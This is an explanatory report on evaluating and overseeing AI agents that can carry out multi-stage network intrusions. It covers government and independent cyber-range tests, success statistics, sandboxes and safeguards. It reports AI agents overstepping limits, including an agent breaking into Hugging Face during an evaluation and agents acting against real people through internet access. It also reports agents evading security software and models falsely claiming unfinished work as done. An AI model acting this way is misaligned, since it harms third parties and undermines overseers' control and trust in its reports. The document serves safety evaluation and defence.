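# Oversight of AI Agents Capable of Multi-Stage Cyber Intrusion

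## What is a multi-stage intrusion by an AI agent, and what does overseeing it involve?

In a multi-stage intrusion, an attacker breaks into a computer network, gains wider access, and then reaches a final objective such as copying data or shutting a system down. Skilled people have carried out such attacks for decades. AI agents have recently taken over a growing share of the work, and in 2026 some completed whole intrusions without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Overseeing such agents means finding out what they can do, deciding who may use them, and responding when one of them breaks into a real system.

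### Agents and the stages of an intrusion

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer), and give it a goal to pursue over many actions without step-by-step instruction. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This loop continues until the model reports the task finished or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international team, defines an agent similarly and adds that it works "with little to no human oversight". A supervisor could in principle approve every command, but an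 agent can issue commands much faster than anyone can read them.

The common reference for the stages of an attack is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It sorts attackers' goals into fifteen "tactics". The table condenses these to five stages and pairs each with its counterpart in an office burglary.

| Stage | What the attacker wants | In a burglary |
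|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack | Watching when the staff go home |
| Initial access | A way into the network | Getting in by a side door |
| Privilege escalation | Higher-level permissions | Finding the caretaker's master key |
| Lateral movement | Other machines on the same network | Going from room to room with the key |
| Objective | Stolen data, or damaged systems | Carrying off the files, or wrecking the archive |

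A foothold is initial access to a network from which an attacker can go further. Much of ATT&CK covers what attackers do between gaining a foothold and reaching their objective, including keeping their access, hiding, and collecting passwords. Attackers go back and repeat stages as they learn more about the network, so the table shows only a typical order. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 edition added techniques that rely on AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

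Attackers often move from one stage to the next by exploiting a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to do so. In the burglary, it would be a defect in the lock that the locksmith has never noticed. Zero-days attract attention because no existing fix stops them, but an intruder does not need one if the network's owner has left known flaws unfixed or allowed weak passwords.

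Finding flaws and completing an intrusion are different abilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged AI systems particularly good at discovering flaws and writing code, but poor at long attack sequences, in which they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and failed to recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, which stopped being true within months. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber capability, similarly wrote in *CyScenarioBench* that a model may do well at individual tasks and still fail to put them in sequence or to repair errors caused by its own actions.

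### Why the length of the chain matters

One of AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Real operations can take weeks or months of expert effort, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attempt. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For 32 steps:

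- at 90% per step, the whole chain succeeds about 3% of the time;
- at 95%, about 19%;
- at 98%, about 52%;
- at 99%, about 72%.

An agent that scores 95% on a test of single steps looks nearly as capable as one that scores 99%, but over the full chain the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds. Gradual progress on individual skills can therefore make agents seem suddenly capable of complete intrusions, and an overseer who watches only those skills may get little warning.

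The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to agents in general in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The results fitted well with a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord inferred that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

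An agent that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to complete a long chain of steps. If an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps can try each step twice, and the two tries are independent, it fails a step only once in 400 times and completes the 32-step chain about 92% of the time instead of 19%. Restarting from the beginning also helps. Ten independent attempts with a 19% chance each give about an 88% chance of at least one success, and an attacker may need only one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) examined transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. AISI found that models got further along its 32-step chain when it allowed them more tokens, which they may have used to retry failed steps or to deliberate longer before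 each step.

Retries help less than this arithmetic suggests, because they are not independent. An agent that lacks a skill will keep failing the step that requires it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. On a defended network, a failed step may also alert the defenders and end the attempt.

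Researchers disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's results, in which the chance of getting through t minutes of work is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the risk of failure changes. The risk is constant if k equals 1 and falls as the task proceeds if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and came to about 0.37 for humans. Ord took this to mean that agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and worse on short ones.

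Zhao objects that the curve cannot support this reading, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 90% of the time in the other half, with no change as a task proceeds. Average success is then about 68% on tasks of 8 steps. A single constant failure rate would predict about 21% at 32 steps, but the true average is 38%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy tasks. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. In Zhao's model, a fitted value of 0.6 sets only a lower limit on k within a task, so the risk of failure could be falling, steady or rising.

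Zhao also ran four experiments on a synthetic task with two openly available models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same opening steps every time. Longer input appeared to be the largest single cause. The effect may be larger or smaller in cyberattacks, but the result weakens the assumption that a step is equally hard alone and inside a long task. Success rates for separate steps are therefore a poor guide to the success of a chain, which is a good reason to test the whole chain in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attack or defence.

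### Two routes to harm

An agent can end up inside someone else's network because a person sent it there, which is misuse. In a well-known case from 2025, groups linked to China used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls this the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Misuse does not have to involve a state. The research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that an agent that writes and runs attack scripts on demand removes the need for much of the skill that beginners lacked.

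The other route is overreach, in which an agent breaks into a system it has no permission to touch while pursuing a legitimate task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had done this during an evaluation to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between "malicious use" and "malfunction", though "malfunction" is a poor description of an agent competently carrying out a difficult intrusion.

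Each route calls for different precautions. Against misuse, developers rely mainly on safeguards: training models to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account controls. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test with prompts written to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and attackers can retry.

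These protections depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. An open-weight model has public parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer's monitoring and account controls do not cover downloaded copies, and a capable user can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot recall the copies if the model proves more dangerous than it first seemed.

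The main barrier against overreach during a test is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. A sandbox works only if its builders have closed every path out, and a configuration error can leave one open. This barrier matters more in capability testing because testers often switch off the safeguards to see what a model can do at full strength, as AISI did for the trials in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A tester may then be running a highly capable attacker with refusals disabled and an instruction to break in. If the agent reaches a real company, someone told it to attack, but not to attack that company. Deciding whether such a case is misuse or overreach requires knowing what the person authorised and what the agent had been told about its surroundings.

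### The tasks of oversight and the main actors

Oversight starts with measuring how far an agent can get, how often, and against what defences, because every later decision depends on these estimates. Developers then decide whether to release the model to everyone, to selected users, or to nobody yet. They tie this decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own frameworks require stronger protection or a halt. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by being able to find zero-days and turn them into working attacks in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

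After an incident, someone has to report it. The victim may know only part of what happened. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Investigators then have to establish what the agent did, what its instructions were and which barrier failed. Much of the evidence is in the developer's records, so an outside investigator needs either the developer's cooperation or the power to compel it. An order to change practices, a fine or a claim for damages may follow. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that security frameworks assume human adversaries and identifiable operators. When an agent overreaches, there may be no person who intended the break-in, which leaves open whether the developer, the tester or the customer should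 be held responsible.

The developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier, do most of the testing and make the release decisions. AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests their models. Its closest US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank commentary, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. US states have also passed laws, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report certain incidents. Evaluators independent of both government and the developers, such as METR and Irregular, test models too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use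 of that model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems.

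## How far do agents get in simulated networks, and how fast is this changing?

The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of fewer than 2 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in some runs, and in December AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they finished. These results come from cyber ranges, which show how far an agent gets through a whole intrusion. A separate measure, the time horizon, uses shorter tasks to estimate how fast agents are improving.

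### How a range test works

Engineers build a range by connecting virtual machines (computers simulated in software) the way a company would connect its servers and office computers, then adding user accounts, files and security settings. The agent receives control of one machine, some tools, a written goal and a token budget, and then works alone. The testers reset the network and repeat the test several times because the same agent may take a different path on each run.

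Ranges differ in where the agent starts. On AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, so the results don't measure its ability to break in. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the agent can send traffic to the network but has no account on it.

In each of the first two ranges, AISI planted a route that a capable attacker could find and follow. The route has 32 steps in The Last Ones and 7 in Cooling Tower. AISI counts how many steps an agent completes, and considers the range solved only if the agent completes all of them in a single run. The average number of steps completed is useful for measuring progress in weaker models, which may improve a great deal before any of them solves a range.

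The steps vary in length, however. In tests of models released up to February 2026, AISI found that the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Those 22 steps would take a human expert roughly 6 of an estimated 14 hours, or about 16 minutes each. The remaining 10 would take about 8 hours, or 48 minutes each. The agent therefore completed more than two-thirds of the steps but less than half of the work as measured by human time. The hours are uncertain. In April, the technology news site The Decoder gave AISI's estimate for the whole range as around 20 hours.

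The token budget limits how much text an agent can read and write. Ten million tokens is very roughly seven million English words, although much of an agent's text is commands and their output. Testers need a limit to keep costs down, and it must be the same for every model if they want to compare models fairly. The size of the budget affects the results so much that a score on a range means little unless the budget is also known.

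### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first published series covered seven models released over eighteen months. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Each generation outperformed the last on the same budget.

AISI then raised the budget to 100 million tokens, which improved results by up to 59%. The number of completed steps grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

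steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b depend on the model. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in AISI's tests at 100 million tokens. It averaged 9.8 steps with a tenth of that budget, so b is about 6.2, and each doubling of the budget added about 1.9 steps. Eighteen months of model development had added about 8 steps on a fixed budget, so a user of Opus 4.6 could get an improvement three-quarters as large just by paying for ten times as many tokens. AISI stresses that this requires "no specific technical sophistication from the operator".

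Using more tokens can only get agents so far through the range. On the same trend line, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, and the trend may not hold that far. Some older models gain little from more tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart of AISI's results in which GPT-4o levels off early, while the newest models climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. This fits METR's finding that newer models adapt better to their mistakes.

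AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits and would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens. A test with a fixed token budget therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve with the same model, and it does so more for newer models.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In results AISI reported in April 2026, it completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development), which completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

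Because the chain has 32 steps, a small gain in reliability at each step could account for the rise from 3 runs to 6. If the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, the success rate per step would need to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment in factories and power stations. It has fewer steps than The Last Ones, but it proved harder for agents. The most recent models in AISI's first series averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps, and no run got past the third, though these models were the first to complete any steps reliably. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first to solve the range, in 3 of 10 runs.

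AISI concluded that capability can jump notably without a new model release, since a later version of the same model can change the estimate. If a developer keeps training a model after an outside body has tested it, the release decision may therefore be based on results for a version the developer no longer uses.

### Zero Energy

Both early ranges were small and almost undefended, so agents might have been succeeding only because the targets were easy. AISI responded by building a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber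 range*.

Zero Energy differs from the earlier ranges mainly in that its designers did not deliberately include an attack route. They tried to follow good security practice throughout and tested whether an agent could find a route they had not intended. An agent could therefore fail because it lacked skill or because no usable route existed, whereas on The Last Ones the designers knew there was a complete route because they had built it.

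The network has separate areas for corporate work, management, and research and development. Each area has its own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling which users may do what on a company's Windows computers. This separation is meant to stop an intruder who takes over one area from automatically controlling the others. Zorz lists several further protections:

- a single central login system, so that users do not have separate passwords for each service;
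- a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrative tasks, which keeps those permissions away from ordinary office machines;
- signatures or encryption on internal traffic, to prevent tampering or eavesdropping;
- endpoint protection, which is software on individual machines that detects and blocks suspicious activity.

The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area and prove it by recovering a particular piece of secret data belonging to the area's main administrator account. It received no guidance beyond this objective.

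Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
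| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attempts. The newer model took about a third as long as its predecessor and cost about 40% as much. Two models that both solve a range every time can therefore still differ a great deal in how useful they would be to an attacker, and the number of successes alone would not show this difference.

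The agents did more than run existing attack tools. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This may be partly because those ranges had planted weaknesses, which an agent can find by recognising a familiar problem, whereas Zero Energy required something closer to original security research.

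The agents had advantages that a real attacker might lack. For example, they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

Success counts cannot show whether the change from no successes to success on every attempt was as abrupt as it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol might have stalled early, or it might have repeatedly failed at one late obstacle. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed would distinguish these cases. A range without a planned route has no ready-made list of steps to count, so testers who remove the route to make a range more realistic also lose some early warning from models that fail.

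### What ten or twelve runs can establish

AISI's success counts come from small numbers of runs, so they are only rough estimates of a model's true success rate on a range, meaning the share of runs it would solve over many repetitions. Three successes in ten runs suggest a rate of about 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could easily produce the same result.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the rate at which a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This calculation gives the following intervals for AISI's results:

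| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
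| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, but this rise could easily be luck. If the 9 successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs, one version would have led by three or more about 37% of the time. The intervals for the two versions also overlap widely, but overlap doesn't prove that they are equally capable, so the direct comparison is more informative. The case that the newer version is stronger rests partly on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never solved.

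The results on Zero Energy are much firmer. A model with true success rate p solves 12 of 12 runs with probability p¹², which is 2.5% when p is about 0.74, so 12 successes would be unlikely if the true rate were much lower. GPT-6 Astra's result is slightly less certain because it excludes unfinished runs. If one unfinished run would have failed, the result would be 11 of 12 and the lower end of the interval would fall from 72% to about 62%.

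Luck is also a poor explanation for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the probability of one model having all the failures and the other all the successes by chance would be 1 in 455.

Small samples can mislead most when a model never succeeds. A model that solves a range 10% of the time will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A tester who saw ten failures might conclude that the model cannot do the task, but an attacker who could make fifty independent attempts with the same model would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

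### An open test from outside government

Outside researchers cannot rerun AISI's tests on The Last Ones because AISI has not made the range public. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that anyone can download. The team, from Fudan University in Shanghai, published its test environments and the software for running them in June 2026.

AgentCyberRange tests two parts of an attack separately. The first, web exploitation, covers getting in from outside. The agent faces 15 real web applications with a total of 110 flaws. Some flaws were publicly known, some were zero-days, and the researchers inserted others. The second part, post-exploitation, covers what happens after the agent has a foothold. It uses 8 simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, some of which have no weakness. Some networks include security software or honeypots, which are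 decoy machines used only to reveal an intruder.

The researchers gave six AI systems the same instructions and the same limit on the number of actions. Because language models sometimes describe work as finished when it is not, verification software checked each claimed success against evidence from the target machines.

The best system was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. It solved 16.1% of the web exploitation tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. The researchers also ran versions of the tasks in which they gave the agent more information in stages. In the web tasks, they first told it which pages contained flaws, then what type of flaw each page had. In the post-exploitation tasks, they first provided a map of the network, then named specific flaws and added hints. With more concrete hints, the success rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%, respectively.

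Hints about where to look roughly doubled the agent's success on web applications, so finding flaws was clearly a large part of the difficulty. Even with the hints, it failed at two-thirds of these tasks, so it often could not exploit a flaw after learning about it. Inside the networks, the hints helped proportionally less, and more than half of the tasks remained unsolved.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The agents missed hidden parts of the applications, gave inconsistent results across repeated runs, failed at long chains of steps, triggered honeypots and left traces that could alert a defender. Some also altered their attacks to get past security software, which the researchers had not planned for. Others unexpectedly found real flaws outside the official list, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular open-source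 program for generating images.

GPT-5.5's similar scores on the two teams' tests measure different things. AISI's figure is the share of attempts that completed one long attack, The Last Ones (3 of 10). The Fudan team's figure is the share of AgentCyberRange's many post-exploitation tasks that the model completed (31.7%), averaged over three runs, on networks that were sometimes defended. AISI also limited tokens, whereas the Fudan team limited the number of actions.

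AgentCyberRange is still a useful check on AISI's work because it comes from a different country and kind of institution and uses more networks. Its results suggest that in mid-2026 a model able to complete AISI's corporate range still failed at most tasks in a broader collection. The six systems tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are little evidence of what the models that solved Zero Energy can do. Because the test is public, other researchers can run newer models on it without waiting for a government body.

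### Time horizons and doubling times

Range results show what a model can do on a particular network, but they are hard to use for measuring a trend because AISI replaced its ranges with harder ones as models improved. Nobody has established how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. AISI estimates the speed of progress with its narrow suite, a larger collection of short, self-contained cyber tasks. In each task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single target. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code).

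For each task, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need. Experts have completed more than a third of the tasks while being timed, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI then measures how often a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths and calculates the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, called its 80% time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

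The method follows METR's work on software tasks, which fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In one common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If k is 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

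A horizon of 16 minutes is a rough measure of task difficulty, based on how long human experts take. It does not mean that the model works for 16 minutes or can do everything an expert can do in that time, since AI models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Human time is useful mainly for comparing models across years.

If the horizon grows by a constant factor each month, its length after m months is

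H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. A model with a horizon of 16 minutes and a doubling time of 8 months would have successors with a horizon of about 45 minutes a year later. With a doubling time of 4.7 months the figure would be about 94 minutes.

AISI has published two estimates of the doubling time: 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The second is measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AISI describes the change as an acceleration. It also acknowledges that both estimates rest on a small number of models, the first on even fewer, so part of the revision may correct an uncertain first figure. Leaving any single model out of the February estimate moves the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

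Other estimates of the pace are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over about the same period, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a separate analysis on a discussion forum, estimated about 5 months from five sets of tasks, ranging from single commands that take a person seconds to security puzzles that take many hours.

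| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Forum analysis, cyber tasks | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| METR's results, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The agreement is reassuring, though the studies share a method and probably many of the same models. Software engineering and cyber work are also closely related, so a model that improves at one will tend to improve at the other. The estimates support a range of about four to five months for the doubling time up to early 2026 better than any exact figure.

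Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The longest task in the narrow suite would take an expert 12 hours, and going from a 16-minute horizon to a 12-hour one takes about 5.5 doublings, or 26 months at the February rate. By May 2026, eight months after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of its tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its token limit.

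AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from these results. It wrote that the two models might be an isolated break from the earlier pace or the start of a faster trend. The narrow suite cannot settle the question, because six long tasks are too few to give a precise horizon. A model that solves nearly all of them could have a true horizon of 12 hours or far more, so the suite can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much.

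AISI had already made the tasks harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep new results comparable with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. Agents also use far more tokens than this in a full intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the limit. The published horizons from this suite therefore measure what models can do under a tight token limit that an attacker would have no reason to adopt.

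Measuring further progress requires longer tasks and harder ranges, which take time to make. According to Constantin, the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, slightly longer than one doubling time at the February rate. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released the model. When the results came out, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

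## What can these tests not show?

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but this doesn't mean that it could break into any company an attacker chose. In a real attack, someone has to get the model to cooperate, get into the network, reach the objective from there, and finish before a defender intervenes. If a, b, c and d are the chances of each of these, given success so far, then

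P(successful intrusion) = a × b × c × d

AISI switched off the safeguards, so a was 1. A setup error gave the agents part of b. No security team was watching, so d was close to 1. The 12 successes are therefore mainly evidence about c, the ability to reach an objective once inside.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker already has an unrestricted copy of the model, that b and d are each 50%, and that c is 100%. The attacker would succeed against one company in four. An attacker with no particular target could try ten companies and have about a 94% chance of getting into at least one. A range result can therefore overstate the danger to a particular well-defended company and still be a fair warning to companies in general.

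### No defenders responding

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but Zorz notes that it had no security operations centre (the team that watches a network for intruders) and no incident response by people or AI. Nobody could notice an agent and lock its account or disconnect a machine. The result therefore overstates the danger to an organisation with an alert security team. According to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), from the news site Thesis9, AISI's test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

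How much defenders would matter depends partly on the agent's speed. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of finding and removing an intruder, an attack lasting 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) would escape them about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) about 11% of the time.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that hiding is still a weak point. On short, well-defined tasks, the model scored 100% in both network attack and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. The whole set has only 22 tasks, so this is weak evidence that models have improved faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. However, the agents on Zero Energy were not instructed to avoid detection, and an agent with a reason to hide might take more care.

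In May, AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests. Until it publishes results from tests against defenders who respond, d will remain the least measured part of the calculation.

### Safeguards switched off

The tests were run with the safeguards off, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cyber work and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. OpenAI provides a version that refuses less to a smaller group of approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

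AISI was right to test without safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. The results apply most directly to an attacker who has stolen the model or found a way around its refusals, and to a developer's own agent that oversteps its task during a test. Comparing them with results from runs with the safeguards on would show how much protection the safeguards add, which would be useful to anyone deciding on a release.

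### Planted weaknesses and an accidental head start

The two older ranges overstate the danger for a simpler reason, which is that they include planted routes and ready-made footholds. AISI drew a suitably modest conclusion from The Last Ones, writing that Claude Mythos Preview "can exploit systems with weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy has no planted route, so its results support a stronger claim.

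However, a configuration mistake in Zero Energy's router restored part of the foothold. It let the agents reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The agents still had no login details. AISI calls their position "assumed compromise", meaning the tester assumes an attacker is already inside.

The error makes the result overstate the agents' ability to break in from outside, by an unknown amount because AISI has not reported runs without it. It has much less effect on the finding about what the agents did once inside. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and failed every time, so the error alone didn't make the range easy. Real attackers also gain footholds without great technical skill, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

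AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold. This would give separate estimates of b and c.

Zero Energy differed from a real company's network in several smaller ways:

| Condition on the range | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A Windows feature that isolates login secrets was off, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines | Overstates the danger to companies that use it |
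| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Overstates the danger to companies that update promptly |
| The agent had only to recover one piece of secret data | Overstates, since many attackers must also copy files or cause damage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear: there were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| The agent had no internet access | Understates, since an attacker could look things up and download tools |

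Testing agents without internet access is safer but less realistic. AISI previously gave agents access in some tests so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. It tightened its controls after agents used that access to act against real people, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The safer tests may measure slightly less of what an agent could do.

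### What counts as hardened

Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict AISI's December result. Its largest set of tests, FrontierCyber, gives a model a security objective on real, current software or hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

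AISI then reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The difference more likely comes from what each organisation means by "hardened" than from a better model, since both tested GPT-6 Astra, though perhaps not the identical version.

AISI's target was a network of many products joined by accounts, permissions and trust between machines. An intruder can sometimes get through a network by exploiting the connections between its parts, even if each part is well protected. Many of Irregular's targets are single products, such as a database or a phone, and the agent has to defeat the product's own defences.

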